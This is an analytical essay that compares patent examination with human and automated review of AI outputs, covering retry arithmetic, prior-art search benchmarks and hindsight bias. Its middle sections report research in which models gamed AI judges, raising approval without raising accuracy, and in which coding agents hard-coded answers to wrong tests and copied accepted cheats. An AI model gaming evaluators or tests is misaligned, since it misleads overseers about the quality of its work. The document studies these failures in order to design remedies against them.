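The patent office as a whole also has a financial reason to grant patents. In fiscal year 2016 an examination cost it about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid only $1,600 and smaller applicants paid half that or less. Fees on granted patents made up much of the difference. A large company that kept a patent in force for its full term paid $12,600 in renewal fees alone. Wasserman (2019), in *Promoting the Useful Arts*, told a Senate subcommittee that she knew of no other federal agency with similar funding. She pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration doesn't collect an extra fee when it approves a drug.

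In a 2013 study, Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the patent office's need for fee income affected its decisions, using all 4.7 million applications from a period of about 20 years. They compared technologies whose patent owners usually renew with those whose owners often don't, and large companies with small applicants, who pay reduced fees. When the office's income fell short of its costs, it granted patents at notably higher rates to the groups that bring in more money.

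Rejections can also be expensive because they are never final. A rejected applicant can pay for continued examination or file a continuation, which is formally a new application, any number of times. Repeat filings grew from 11 percent of applications in fiscal year 1980 to 40 percent in 2012. Granting a patent usually ends them. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), Frakes and Wasserman asked whether the office granted more patents to avoid repeat filings when it was short of money.

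They ranked 37 groups of technologies by how often applicants refiled. Software, surgical instruments and genetics were near the top, and furniture and clothing were near the bottom. They gave the office a financial score for each year by dividing the fees from existing patents by the net cost of pending examinations. Then they checked whether the gap in grant rates between high-refiling and low-refiling technologies widened as the score fell. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between technologies and office-wide changes in leniency.

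The gap hardly changed in the early 1990s, when the office's finances were healthy. Between 1994 and 1995, the score fell by about 23 percent and the gap grew by roughly 11 percentage points. By 2008, when the finances were at their worst, the gap was about 16 points wider than in 1991. Repeat filings in the high-refiling technologies also fell relative to the others, as one would expect if the office was granting patents to prevent refiling.

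This evidence depends on one long financial decline, so anything else that favored software and medical patents over the same years, such as better applications, could have produced a similar pattern. Frakes and Wasserman reply that better applications would have raised every examiner's grant rate, whereas the effect was stronger among senior examiners. But they compared fields with mostly senior staff to fields with mostly junior staff, and those fields may have differed in other ways. The study also does not directly measure whether the extra patents were valid. It is fairly good evidence that finances influenced decisions, but weaker evidence about the number of false grants.

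A team reviewing AI outputs could face the same temptation if its managers judge it by the length of its queue, because accepting an output is the quickest way to stop it from coming back.

In 2017 Frakes and Wasserman proposed that examination fees should cover the cost of examination, that the patent office should stop charging for issuing a patent, and that renewal fees should go into a separate fund to subsidize small applicants. They would also allow only one repeat filing per application. Higher fees might discourage some inventors. Frakes and Wasserman cite evidence that small increases have little effect on the number of applications, but they have to extrapolate to argue that doubling or tripling the fees would be safe. A cap on repeat filings would affect drug companies, which often refile in good faith to refine their claims as they learn more about a product. Applicants who think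 the examiner is wrong could still appeal. The office tried to introduce a cap in 2007, but a court blocked it just before it was due to take effect, and the office gave up in 2009.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If a flawed output passes one review with probability p, it fails n independent reviews in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

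With p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 65 percent. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the reviewer would have to reduce p to about 1 percent.

Retries also rescue good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejected. Suppose there are 50 good and 50 flawed outputs, and the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of judging an output correctly on each try. The average results would be as follows.

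| Tries allowed | Good outputs accepted | Flawed outputs accepted | Flawed share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 3 | 49.95 | 13.6 | 21% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 32.6 | 39% |

Allowing a second submission adds 4.5 good outputs and 4.5 flawed ones to those accepted, which may be worthwhile if losing a discovery is as bad as accepting a mistake. Allowing a third adds about half a good output and four more flawed ones.

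Tries are rarely independent. If a reviewer applies the same fixed test to an unchanged output, the verdict will be the same every time, so the chance of passing stays at 10 percent. Flawed outputs also vary in how likely they are to pass. If half of them have a 20 percent chance at each try and the other half have none, the average is still 10 percent, but only 45 percent get through in ten tries. But a submitter who learns from rejections can do better than the formula predicts. If p starts at 10 percent and rises by 5 points after each rejection, the chance of passing within five tries is 68 percent, compared with 41 percent for independent tries.

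### Training and selecting against a judge

An AI system can make many attempts before anyone sees a submission. It can generate a thousand candidates and submit the one an AI judge scores highest, or its developer can train it on the judge's verdicts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats training, selection and prompt rewriting as three ways of exploiting the same evaluator mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the score keeps improving under too much optimization pressure while actual quality levels off and then declines.

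Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school math problems, rewarding them when an AI judge that didn't see the correct answers approved their solutions. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, approval rose wherever Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never improved by more than 4 percentage points. In one pairing, approval rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. Even the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

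In the formula, training increases p. That judge accepted about 16 percent of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and about 47 percent late in training. The weakest judges' acceptance rate reached 99 percent, so a better judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. As a control, Wang also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by about 5 points, which suggests that the judge caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its flat results are harder to interpret.

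Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger gap between approval and accuracy when a model learned from its own verdicts. The model approved 72 percent of its answers before training and 94 percent afterward, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When it could reason, it started at 84 percent accuracy and the gap was only about 9 points, since there were fewer wrong answers to approve. The low-accuracy case may be closer to AI discovery, where most attempts at a hard problem probably fail.

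Adding more judges didn't help much. When three judges from different model families all had to agree, they still accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterward. Zhou attributes this to all three responding to how plausible an answer looks. The problem also appeared without training, when a model generated several candidates and kept the one the judge preferred.

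Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's worked much better, reducing the acceptance of wrong answers from 72 percent to about 1 percent. But this was possible because the judge could solve most of the problems itself. An overseer usually can't reproduce a new discovery by itself, though it might be able to recompute individual steps or figures.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a much cruder exploit, in which an automatic optimizer identified the keywords a judge favored and rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with them. The paper also shows how easily a developer can overestimate a judge. One judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the small sample its developers had used for tuning, but only 52 percent on the full set.

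### When other agents see what passed

Cheating can also spread between AI agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

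Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. This reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings worked better if the check hadn't already accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent who copied an accepted one.

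Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly right. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any other agent do it. The second is that agents learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats.

These experiments are an extreme case because honest code could never pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them and relied mainly on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to other systems. But the experiments suggest that one false grant can lead to more, which is a reason to check outputs carefully before other agents see them as accepted.

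### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to reverse the default, so that an overseer accepts an output only after writing down why it meets the standard. When time is short, overseers would then wrongly reject outputs instead of wrongly accepting them. This would probably be hardest on the most original work, since it is easier to justify an output that resembles earlier successes. Overseers could reduce this harm by keeping outputs out of high-stakes uses until a longer review, instead of rejecting them. But that would create a backlog, and the history of the USPTO suggests that a backlog can push reviewers toward acceptance.

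Charging for retries works well if submitters know which outputs are flawed. In the table's example, a good output has a 90 percent chance of acceptance at each try and a flawed one has a 10 percent chance, so a charge between 10 and 90 percent of the value of acceptance would discourage only the flawed ones. But an AI system or its developer may not know which outputs are flawed. After one rejection, 5 good and 45 flawed outputs remain, and one picked at random has an 18 percent chance of passing next time. If submitters can't tell them apart, any charge above 18 percent of the value will stop the good resubmissions too.

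The charge also has to be large enough to deter resubmissions. In fiscal year 2010, large applicants paid the USPTO $810 for continued examination, less than half of the office's cost of roughly $1,700. AI developers may hardly notice a fee of that size, given that OpenAI found ten mathematical results for about $2,000. A fixed allowance of reviewer hours for each team would probably be a stronger deterrent.

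A cap is simpler, and the example supports the limit of one retry that Frakes and Wasserman proposed. But an AI system can quickly produce a superficially new version of a failed output, so the cap should apply to the claim rather than the document. Private attempts are a bigger loophole. If a team tests 1,000 flawed candidates on a copy of the judge and each has a 1 percent chance of passing, about ten will pass. The team can then submit one of them as its first try. To prevent this, a developer should keep the final judge out of training and candidate selection, and require teams to report how many candidates they generated.

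Finally, a developer could give each new reviewer the full history of earlier attempts. The reviewer would start from the previous objections and check whether the submitter had answered them. If this reduced a flawed output's chance of passing from 10 percent on the first try to 2 percent on each later one, its chance of passing at least once in ten tries would fall from 65 to 25 percent. But a mistaken rejection would also count against a good output, so submitters would need a way to appeal, and reviewers would need enough time to read the history. Patent examiners can already consult the record of earlier rounds, but Mark Lemley and Kimberly Moore have argued that repeat filings may still wear them down.

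The developer should be more careful about showing this history to other AI agents, since Vaid's agents copied even rejected cheats. Vaid did not test whether removing those cheats from the record would stop the copying. Removing every failed output would prevent agents from learning from honest mistakes. As a compromise, the developer could tell agents why an output failed without showing them the output.

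## Searching for earlier work

If the examiner's search misses the tackle catalog and the two earlier patents, the examiner has nothing to enter in the claim chart for the fishing lure, and the angler gets a patent even if shops sold the same lure decades ago. An overseer of an AI discovery system depends on search in the same way, because once a result is known to be correct, the next question is often whether somebody else found it first.

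### How an examiner searches

Examiners combine several search methods because each misses different documents. The US and European patent offices share a classification system that sorts patents by subject, and one of its groups covers artificial bait that gives off light, sound or scent. An examiner can read through that group without guessing which words an earlier inventor used. But a float isn't bait, so the night-float patent would probably be in a different group.

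Keyword searches cover many subjects at once. The examiner might search for every document that mentions a lure or bait near the word "rattle" or "bead". This finds a relevant patent in an unexpected class, but misses one that uses "metallic sphere" instead of "bead".

Similarity tools help when documents describe the same thing in different words. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the documents closest to the application. But it ranks documents by overall resemblance. The night-float patent has only one of the lure's four features, so it could end up far down the list, even though it is the document the examiner needs for an obviousness rejection.

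Scientific papers, catalogs, manuals and web pages are even harder to search. They are spread over many databases with no common classification, and some were never put online.

Whatever the search method, an examiner who found the catalog could stop looking, because it alone would prove that the lure is old. No search can prove that the lure is new, because the next document might be the catalog. In practice, examiners stop when they run out of time, so a grant partly reflects how good the search was.

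### Whose documents examiners use

In *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (2009), Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat studied every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003. Examiners added 63 percent of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 percent of patents. Applicants don't have to search for earlier work, and many apparently had nothing to disclose.

*Do applicant patent citations matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013) looked at rejections in more than a thousand cases, because a citation on a patent's front page may have played no part in the decision. Examiners based their rejections almost entirely on documents they had found themselves, and rarely on documents from the applicant.

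One explanation is that applicants write their claims around the documents they know, so those documents seldom defeat the claims. Another is that examiners don't read long disclosure lists closely. The first would do little harm, but if the second is right, examiners may be overlooking good evidence already in the file.

To find out which explanation matters more, the patent office could give each application in a set to two examiners and show the disclosures to only one of them. If the examiners with the disclosures rejected noticeably more applications, the lists would contain evidence worth the reading time.

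An overseer should be similarly careful with an AI system's own list of related work. The list is a reasonable place to start, but the system may have shaped its claim around those papers, so the list can't replace an independent search.

Examiners also cite mostly patents. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects the first decisions on 1,000 US applications, in which examiners cited 2,946 patents and 178 scientific papers, so papers made up about 6 percent of the total. The share of all non-patent documents could be higher, since the collection doesn't cover catalogs or websites. Even so, AI outputs such as proofs and research ideas mostly overlap with papers, preprints and code, and examiners' habits are least useful as a guide to searching those sources.

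Peer-to-Patent, a trial that New York Law School ran with the USPTO from 2007, asked the public to help examiners find earlier work. Volunteers read pending applications, mostly on software, and posted documents they thought were relevant. They then voted on the documents, and the site sent the top ten to the examiner. Examiners used some of these to reject claims, but relied on their own searches for most applications.

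The trial is evidence that outsiders sometimes know of documents an examiner would miss. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because applicants had to agree to take part, and those who suspect their invention is old have little reason to invite the public to look. This selection effect means the applications studied weren't typical. Volunteers may be happy to look at a few dozen interesting applications, but hundreds of new manuscripts from an AI developer would soon exhaust their patience.

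### An AI agent and a million patents

If neither examiners nor volunteers have enough time, AI agents could do more of the searching. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the benchmark PatEx-Bench, which uses their 1,000 applications to test how well agents search.

Each agent receives an application as the applicant first filed it. It can search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers, but only those published before the filing date. It has three search tools: one for exact combinations of keywords, one that ranks documents by shared words, and one that ranks them by similarity of meaning. A search returns only titles and abstracts, so the agent has to open a document to read more. After at most 50 steps, it writes an office action and lists the documents it relied on.

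Wang and colleagues then compare the agent's work with the human examiner's. They measure search recall, the share of the relevant earlier documents that a search finds, and count the examiner's citations as the relevant documents. They also record how many of the cited documents the agent opened and how many it used in its office action. The table gives the results for some of the agents, in percent.

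| Agent | Examiner's references found | Opened | Used | Decisions that matched the examiner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1 | 26.8 | 24.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5 | 21.8 | 19.5 | 87.6 |
| PatEx-Agent, a small model trained for this task | 38.7 | 23.2 | 18.2 | 82.9 |
| The same small model before training | 23.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 69.7 |

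Claude Opus 5 was the best searcher, but it missed just over half of the examiner's references. It also did not use about a third of those it found, in most cases because it saw the title and abstract and decided not to open the document. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nearly as many references but used far fewer, so better search tools alone would probably not have helped it much.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, reasoned about its searches and rephrased them, but its first 100 results included no more of the examiner-cited patents than those of a good single search. The agent found 45.7 percent of the cited patents, while PatEmbed-Large, a similarity model built for patents, found 46.0 percent. However, PatEmbed-Large can't explain why a patent matters or write the rejection.

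Training helped more. Wang and colleagues had a larger model carry out 10,000 searches and selected about 3,000 good ones without using any examiner's citations. They preferred searches in which the agent opened highly ranked documents, changed its queries based on what it read, and supported its conclusions with documents it had opened. Training a small model on these searches raised the share of references it found from 23.2 to 38.7 percent. Training it instead on 3,000 randomly chosen searches didn't improve the share of references it used.

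The patent office has also started to offer AI search to applicants. In a pilot that began in October 2025, an applicant can pay for an automated search before the examiner starts work. The software returns up to ten documents, and the applicant can then narrow the claims, abandon the application or do nothing.

Warning applicants early is a good idea, but ten documents is a short list. On PatEx-Bench, even PatEmbed-Large had only 22.7 percent of the examiner-cited patents in its top ten. If the office's tool is about as good, a list with nothing worrying in it should not reassure an applicant much. The pilot also can't easily show what the tool misses, since applicants who pay to join are probably more careful than most. The office could check this by running the tool on a random sample of ordinary applications and comparing its lists with what the examiners later cite.

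### Matching the decision without finding the documents

An agent can miss half the references and still match 87 percent of the examiner's decisions, probably because most first decisions are rejections. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?* cites a statistical study of applications filed from 1996 to 2005, in which 86.4 percent received a first rejection and 11.4 percent were allowed at once. Applicants abandoned the rest before any decision, so about 88 percent of first decisions were rejections.

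A program that rejected everything without reading it would have matched about 88 percent of those decisions. The applications in PatEx-Bench were selected differently, so the figure for the benchmark could be a few points higher or lower. But an accuracy of 87 percent is no evidence that the agent can tell new inventions from old ones. Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly higher even though it was much worse at searching, which is further reason to doubt that the score measures this ability.

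A first rejection doesn't mean the invention is old, since the examiner may have objected only to unclear wording. Carley and Hegde followed 2.15 million applications in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?* and found that 55.8 percent eventually became patents, even without counting related applications filed along the way.

An earlier benchmark from the same research group suggests that models' decisions may depend very little on the documents. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 480 applications through several rounds of argument, and none of the ten models tested matched more than 52.8 percent of the decisions. GPT-5-mini matched 51.4 percent with no earlier documents and 50.0 percent with the examiner's own references. These models were weaker than the leading agents on PatEx-Bench, but if having the right documents makes no difference to a model's decisions,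 its accuracy doesn't measure how well it searched.

Comparing a claim with a document is difficult even when no search is needed. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, gave models patent claims, each with the closest earlier patent that a European examiner had found. Half the claims were new compared with that patent. The best language model was right 70.7 percent of the time, while a much simpler classifier that saw only the claim was right 75.2 percent of the time.

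The classifier had learned a shortcut based on wording. Most of the claims that counted as new came from granted patents. Applicants had already narrowed these claims in response to objections, and narrowed claims contain more words such as "wherein" and "characterized". Knappich and colleagues had removed the most obvious clue, the length of the claim, but the classifier used others. They report a similar shortcut in the US examination data from Lim, Nam and colleagues' *PANORAMA* (2025).

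The language models seem to have been doing the real task, though not very well. On the claims that the classifier got wrong, the best model was still right 67.5 percent of the time. The classifier scored higher overall, but it would be useless for a claim written in an unusual style and misleading if an AI system learned to add the word "wherein".

Knappich and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into features and having the model examine them one at a time, as in a claim chart. This made the largest model considerably better at identifying new features, but the accuracy of its verdicts on whole claims fell from 69.1 to 63.3 percent. An overseer might therefore use the model to fill in the chart and leave the verdict to a person.

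Models show a similar split between good arguments and poor verdicts on benchmarks built from scientific papers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) took 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and converted reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models rated a test set of 277 ideas, given the titles and abstracts of related papers. GPT-5 did best, scoring 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives the five ratings equal weight. No model correctly identified any idea that reviewers had rated 1.

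These results are very weak. Choosing among the five ratings at random would score about 18.5 on the same measure. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by only 0.86. Its written explanations mentioned about 90 percent of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out, but its ratings didn't give these overlaps enough weight. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better, but they would need to improve a lot to be useful as judges.

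*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to comment on the novelty of 1,684 language-processing papers, based on what each paper's introduction claimed was new. The best model's comments covered about 27 percent of the points that human reviewers had made. That figure depends on how similar two comments must be to count as the same point. Most of the papers had been accepted, so the result is weak evidence about how well models spot unoriginal work. It does suggest that a model working from a paper's own claims of novelty will miss most of what an expert notices.

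### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an overseer receives 100 correct outputs, 50 of which are already in the literature. A search flags 49 percent of the old ones, roughly Claude Opus 5's recall on PatEx-Bench, and never mistakes a new output for an old one. On average, it flags 24.5 old outputs and misses 25.5. The unflagged outputs are these 25.5 and the 50 new ones, so the chance that an unflagged output is old is 25.5 / 75.5, or about 34 percent.

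More generally, if a share *q* of outputs is old and the search catches a share *r* of those, the chance that a clean output is old is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)].

The table gives this chance for several values. The first two catch rates are the shares of references that Claude Opus 5 used and found.

| Share of old outputs the search catches | 20% of outputs are old | 50% are old | 80% are old |
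|---|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 48.7% | 11% | 34% | 67% |
| 75% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

The share of old outputs matters as much as the quality of the search. In the study of 13 AI solutions to Erdős problems, eight were already in the literature. If that share were typical and a search that catches 49 percent of old solutions found no match, there would still be a 45 percent chance that the solution was old. If half of the outputs were old, the search would have to catch about 95 percent of them to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

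Searching twice helps if the second search finds what the first one missed. If two independent searches each catch 49 percent of old outputs, an output that passes both has about a 21 percent chance of being old, compared with 34 percent after one search. But searches tend to miss the same documents. If the second search catches only a fifth of the old outputs that the first one missed, the chance is still 29 percent.

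PatEx-Bench gives some idea of how much search methods overlap. The small trained model found 37.2 percent of references with only the tool that ranks by meaning, and 38.7 percent when both keyword tools were added. This small gain suggests that an overseer would do better to use a different kind of source for the second search, such as a specialist in the field or literature in another language.

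### Why recall is only a rough guide to the catch rate

The calculation treats recall over references as if it were the share of old outputs that a search catches. That share could be much higher or lower than the recall.

Examiners in PatEx-Bench cite about three documents per application. If any one of three documents would be enough to show an invention is old, and the search has an independent 49 percent chance of finding each, it will find at least one 87 percent of the time. If the rejection needs two particular documents together, as with the light-up lure, the search will find both only 24 percent of the time. If half of the outputs are old, an output that passes the search would have about a 12 percent chance of being old in the first case and 43 percent in the second.

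A test by Patsnap, which sells patent search software, shows that this gap can be real. In July 2026, the company ran its AI search agent on 340 applications to look for what patent offices call X documents, which count against a claim on their own. The agent found at least one X document in 85 percent of cases, but only 37 percent of all the X documents. Patsnap has an interest in choosing a flattering test, so the 85 percent may be too high for other uses, but the large difference between the two figures comes from the same searches.

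Recall can also understate an agent's performance because the examiner's list isn't complete. An agent that finds a different patent showing the same features gets no credit, though that patent would defeat the claim just as well.

Other problems make recall too optimistic. Wang and colleagues checked that every document the examiner cited was in their collection, but in practice the crucial document may not be in any database. Their collection is also much smaller than the full patent record, so a search has fewer irrelevant documents to rule out. Finally, recall is measured only on documents that an examiner found, and the ones examiners miss are probably harder for an agent to find too.

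A searcher can also find a relevant document and fail to recognize it. An overseer who has an agent search and then reads only its report should start from a figure closer to 32 percent than 49 percent, before any of these adjustments.

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to run the search on outputs known to be old and count how many it identifies. Researchers have done this for AI-written research ideas.

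### Copied ideas in AI-written research

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by AI. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these as new proposals with an existing system and took the other 14 from earlier studies, which had published them to show what such systems could do. They told the experts to assume that each document was copied and to look for the source. When an expert found one, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the original paper's authors to ask whether they agreed.

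The original authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent) contained a method copied outright or taken in large part from earlier papers without credit. The figure was 36 percent if cases where the authors couldn't be reached are included. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples.

One of these proposed a way to measure a language model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". It matched a 2023 paper step by step, except that the paper called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. Experts in the earlier study had rated this system's ideas as more novel than ideas written by people. They judged how new the ideas seemed and had not been asked to search for sources.

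Telling experts to assume copying could make them see it where it doesn't exist. In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more on the five-point scale. The 24 percent already includes these corrections. The experts also had limited time, so they may have missed other sources. The sample is small and all the topics came from language processing, so the percentage may not apply to other fields or newer systems.

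The system that wrote the new proposals already had a check for copying, in which an AI model searched an academic database for the ten most similar papers and compared the proposal with each. This check discards only about 1 percent of proposals. Among the 36 that passed, the original authors confirmed copying in seven, or 19 percent. At these rates, even if every discarded proposal was a copy, the check would have caught only about one copy in 20.

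To test such checks on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. When a model was given both a proposal and its source, it recognized the copying about 89 percent of the time. When models had to find the source themselves through the academic database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51 percent of the copies and GPT-4o caught 69 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on.

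These are actual catch rates, and they give context for the best agent's recall on PatEx-Bench. At these rates, if half of the outputs were old, an output that passed the check would have a 24 to 33 percent chance of being copied. But the test was easier than the real task because each proposal had a single source. It also included only copies, so it couldn't measure how often the checks would wrongly flag an original idea as copied.

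The drop from 89 percent to 51 or 69 percent is mostly a failure to find the source. On patents, the best model was right only about 70 percent of the time even when given the closest patent. But the tasks differ, because a disguised paper resembles its source throughout, while a patent claim may differ from an earlier patent by a single feature that decides the case.

An automatic check can also make the remaining copies harder to find, even if no one intends this. If a system generates hundreds of ideas and discards those that a similarity search recognizes, the surviving copies are those with the most unfamiliar wording. If the developer also trains the system on the results of the check, the effect will probably be stronger.

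An overseer can counter this by rewriting the claim before searching. A reviewer who replaced "resonance graph" with a plain description, such as a table of how similar each pair of answers is, would be much more likely to find the 2023 paper. Searching for each part of a method separately would help with outputs that combine two or three sources. It would also help to ask one reviewer to assume that the output is copied and find the source, as Gupta and Pruthi asked their experts to do.

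### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil mistakenly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mistake came from reading too much into the problems' "open" status on the website that collects them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. The site has hundreds of problems, and no one had searched the literature thoroughly for each of them.

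GPT-5 had searched better than the website had. It found solutions in papers that were hard to connect with the problems, sometimes because the papers used different terminology. The same ability could be very useful to an overseer, who could give a claimed discovery to a second AI system and ask it only to find an earlier solution.

Developers could avoid such mistakes by reporting correctness and novelty separately. A proof checker can support a claim that a solution is correct. For novelty, the developer should say who searched, which sources and terms they used, and what the closest earlier result was. Readers could then have seen that the only evidence of novelty was that Bloom's website listed the problem as open.

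How thoroughly an overseer searches for earlier work should depend on what they plan to do with the output. If a team only wants to use a theorem, it may not matter much that someone proved it in 1975. Novelty matters more when a developer is claiming credit, applying for a patent or using the result as evidence of what its system can do. If the result used as evidence is old, the system may have found it in its training data, and the developer would then overestimate how well the system handles problems that nobody has solved.

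## Judging obviousness when the answer is already known

A search often finds every part of an invention but no earlier example of the whole. The examiner then has to decide whether combining the parts would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Oppenheimer, in *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem*, reports that obviousness was the most common ground for rejecting claims in the year to February 2024, at 39 percent of rejections.

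It is hard for a patent examiner to judge whether an invention was obvious after reading the application, which explains how to make it. The examiner learns exactly how to combine the earlier documents before deciding whether the combination was obvious, and is then supposed to disregard the explanation. An overseer who has just read an AI system's proof has the same difficulty judging whether the proof was obvious.

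### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a result more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff began studying it as a graduate student in psychology. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) traces the idea to an article by Paul Meehl, who had noticed that clinicians often feel they knew all along how a case would turn out. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, many of these people recalled higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened.

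In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff described historical, political and clinical cases and asked people how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who were told which outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than people who had read only the background. The difference remained when Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Patent law similarly requires examiners to judge whether an invention would have been obvious as if they had not already seen it.

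Knowing the invention also affects which earlier documents the examiner looks at. In a 1966 case, Judge Giles Rich pictured an inventor in a workshop with all the prior art hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, point out that the walls must hold the unhelpful documents as well as the helpful ones. An examiner who searches for the features of the claim finds the rattling-lure patent and the night-float patent, and can then easily see how to make a rattling lure that lights up. The designer had millions of patents to choose from and no sign that those two belonged together.

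### Mandel's mock jurors

The law professor Gregory Mandel applied Fischhoff's method to patents in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). Law students playing jurors read roughly one page describing the earlier technology and a problem that an inventor was trying to solve. The two problems, both from real court cases, were how to teach baseball pitches without individual coaching and how to give a fishing lure a salty taste.

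Some participants judged from this description alone whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Others also read the inventor's solution, which was to mark finger positions on the baseball or to mix salt into the plastic of the lure. Mandel ran a similar comparison in a follow-up study, with and without an explicit suggestion in the earlier documents to combine them.

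| Scenario | Called it obvious without seeing the invention | Called it obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (2006) | 24% | 76% |
| Salty lure (2006) | 23% | 59% |
| Follow-up, no suggestion to combine | 42% | 71% |
| Follow-up, explicit suggestion to combine | 49% | 85% |

Some of the 2006 participants also received a warning about hindsight, adapted from real jury instructions, but it made no noticeable difference. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a post on Peter Zura's patent blog, adds that people who called an invention obvious after seeing it were more confident than people who hadn't seen it. A reviewer's confidence that a result was easy is therefore poor evidence that it was easy.

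Mandel's follow-up, *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), tested whether legal rules reduce the effect of hindsight. One rule, the suggestion test, requires some reason to combine earlier documents, found either in the prior art or in the knowledge of the field. According to Zura's summary, *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006), jurors who received instructions on this test were just as affected by hindsight as jurors who didn't. Instructions on the Supreme Court's *Graham* questions made no significant difference either.

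Mandel concluded that the only known cure is to split the decision. A jury would hear about the problem and the prior art, decide whether a solution would have been obvious, and only then learn what the inventor did. The jury would still need a second stage to judge the specific invention, in which jurors would write down reasons the invention might not have happened. Mandel recommended splitting the decision at the patent office too. The evidence for this comes mainly from participants who never saw the invention. They answered differently from those who did, but this doesn't show that people who answer first will stick to their answer once they see the invention.

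### Is the difference a mistake?

Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel measured a bias, partly because of how the question was worded. Participants who hadn't seen the invention had to judge whether *a* solution was obvious, so they first had to consider whether any solution existed. The others judged a particular solution that they knew had worked. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two groups' answers.

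They also object that a page of background is much less than a court would hear. At a trial, the inventor's lawyer describes the failed attempts, and the other side explains how the earlier technology leads to the invention. People with little other information may rely heavily on the solution because it is the only thing they understand.

Finally, a bias is a departure from the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for the baseball or the lure. In each of the real cases, two judges thought the invention obvious and two did not. Lunney and Johnson suggest that 76 and 59 percent may be closer to the truth than 24 and 23 percent. This is a fair challenge, but the judges' votes are weak evidence of the right answer, because the judges had also seen the inventions. Lunney and Johnson admit that the court results aren't a satisfactory standard.

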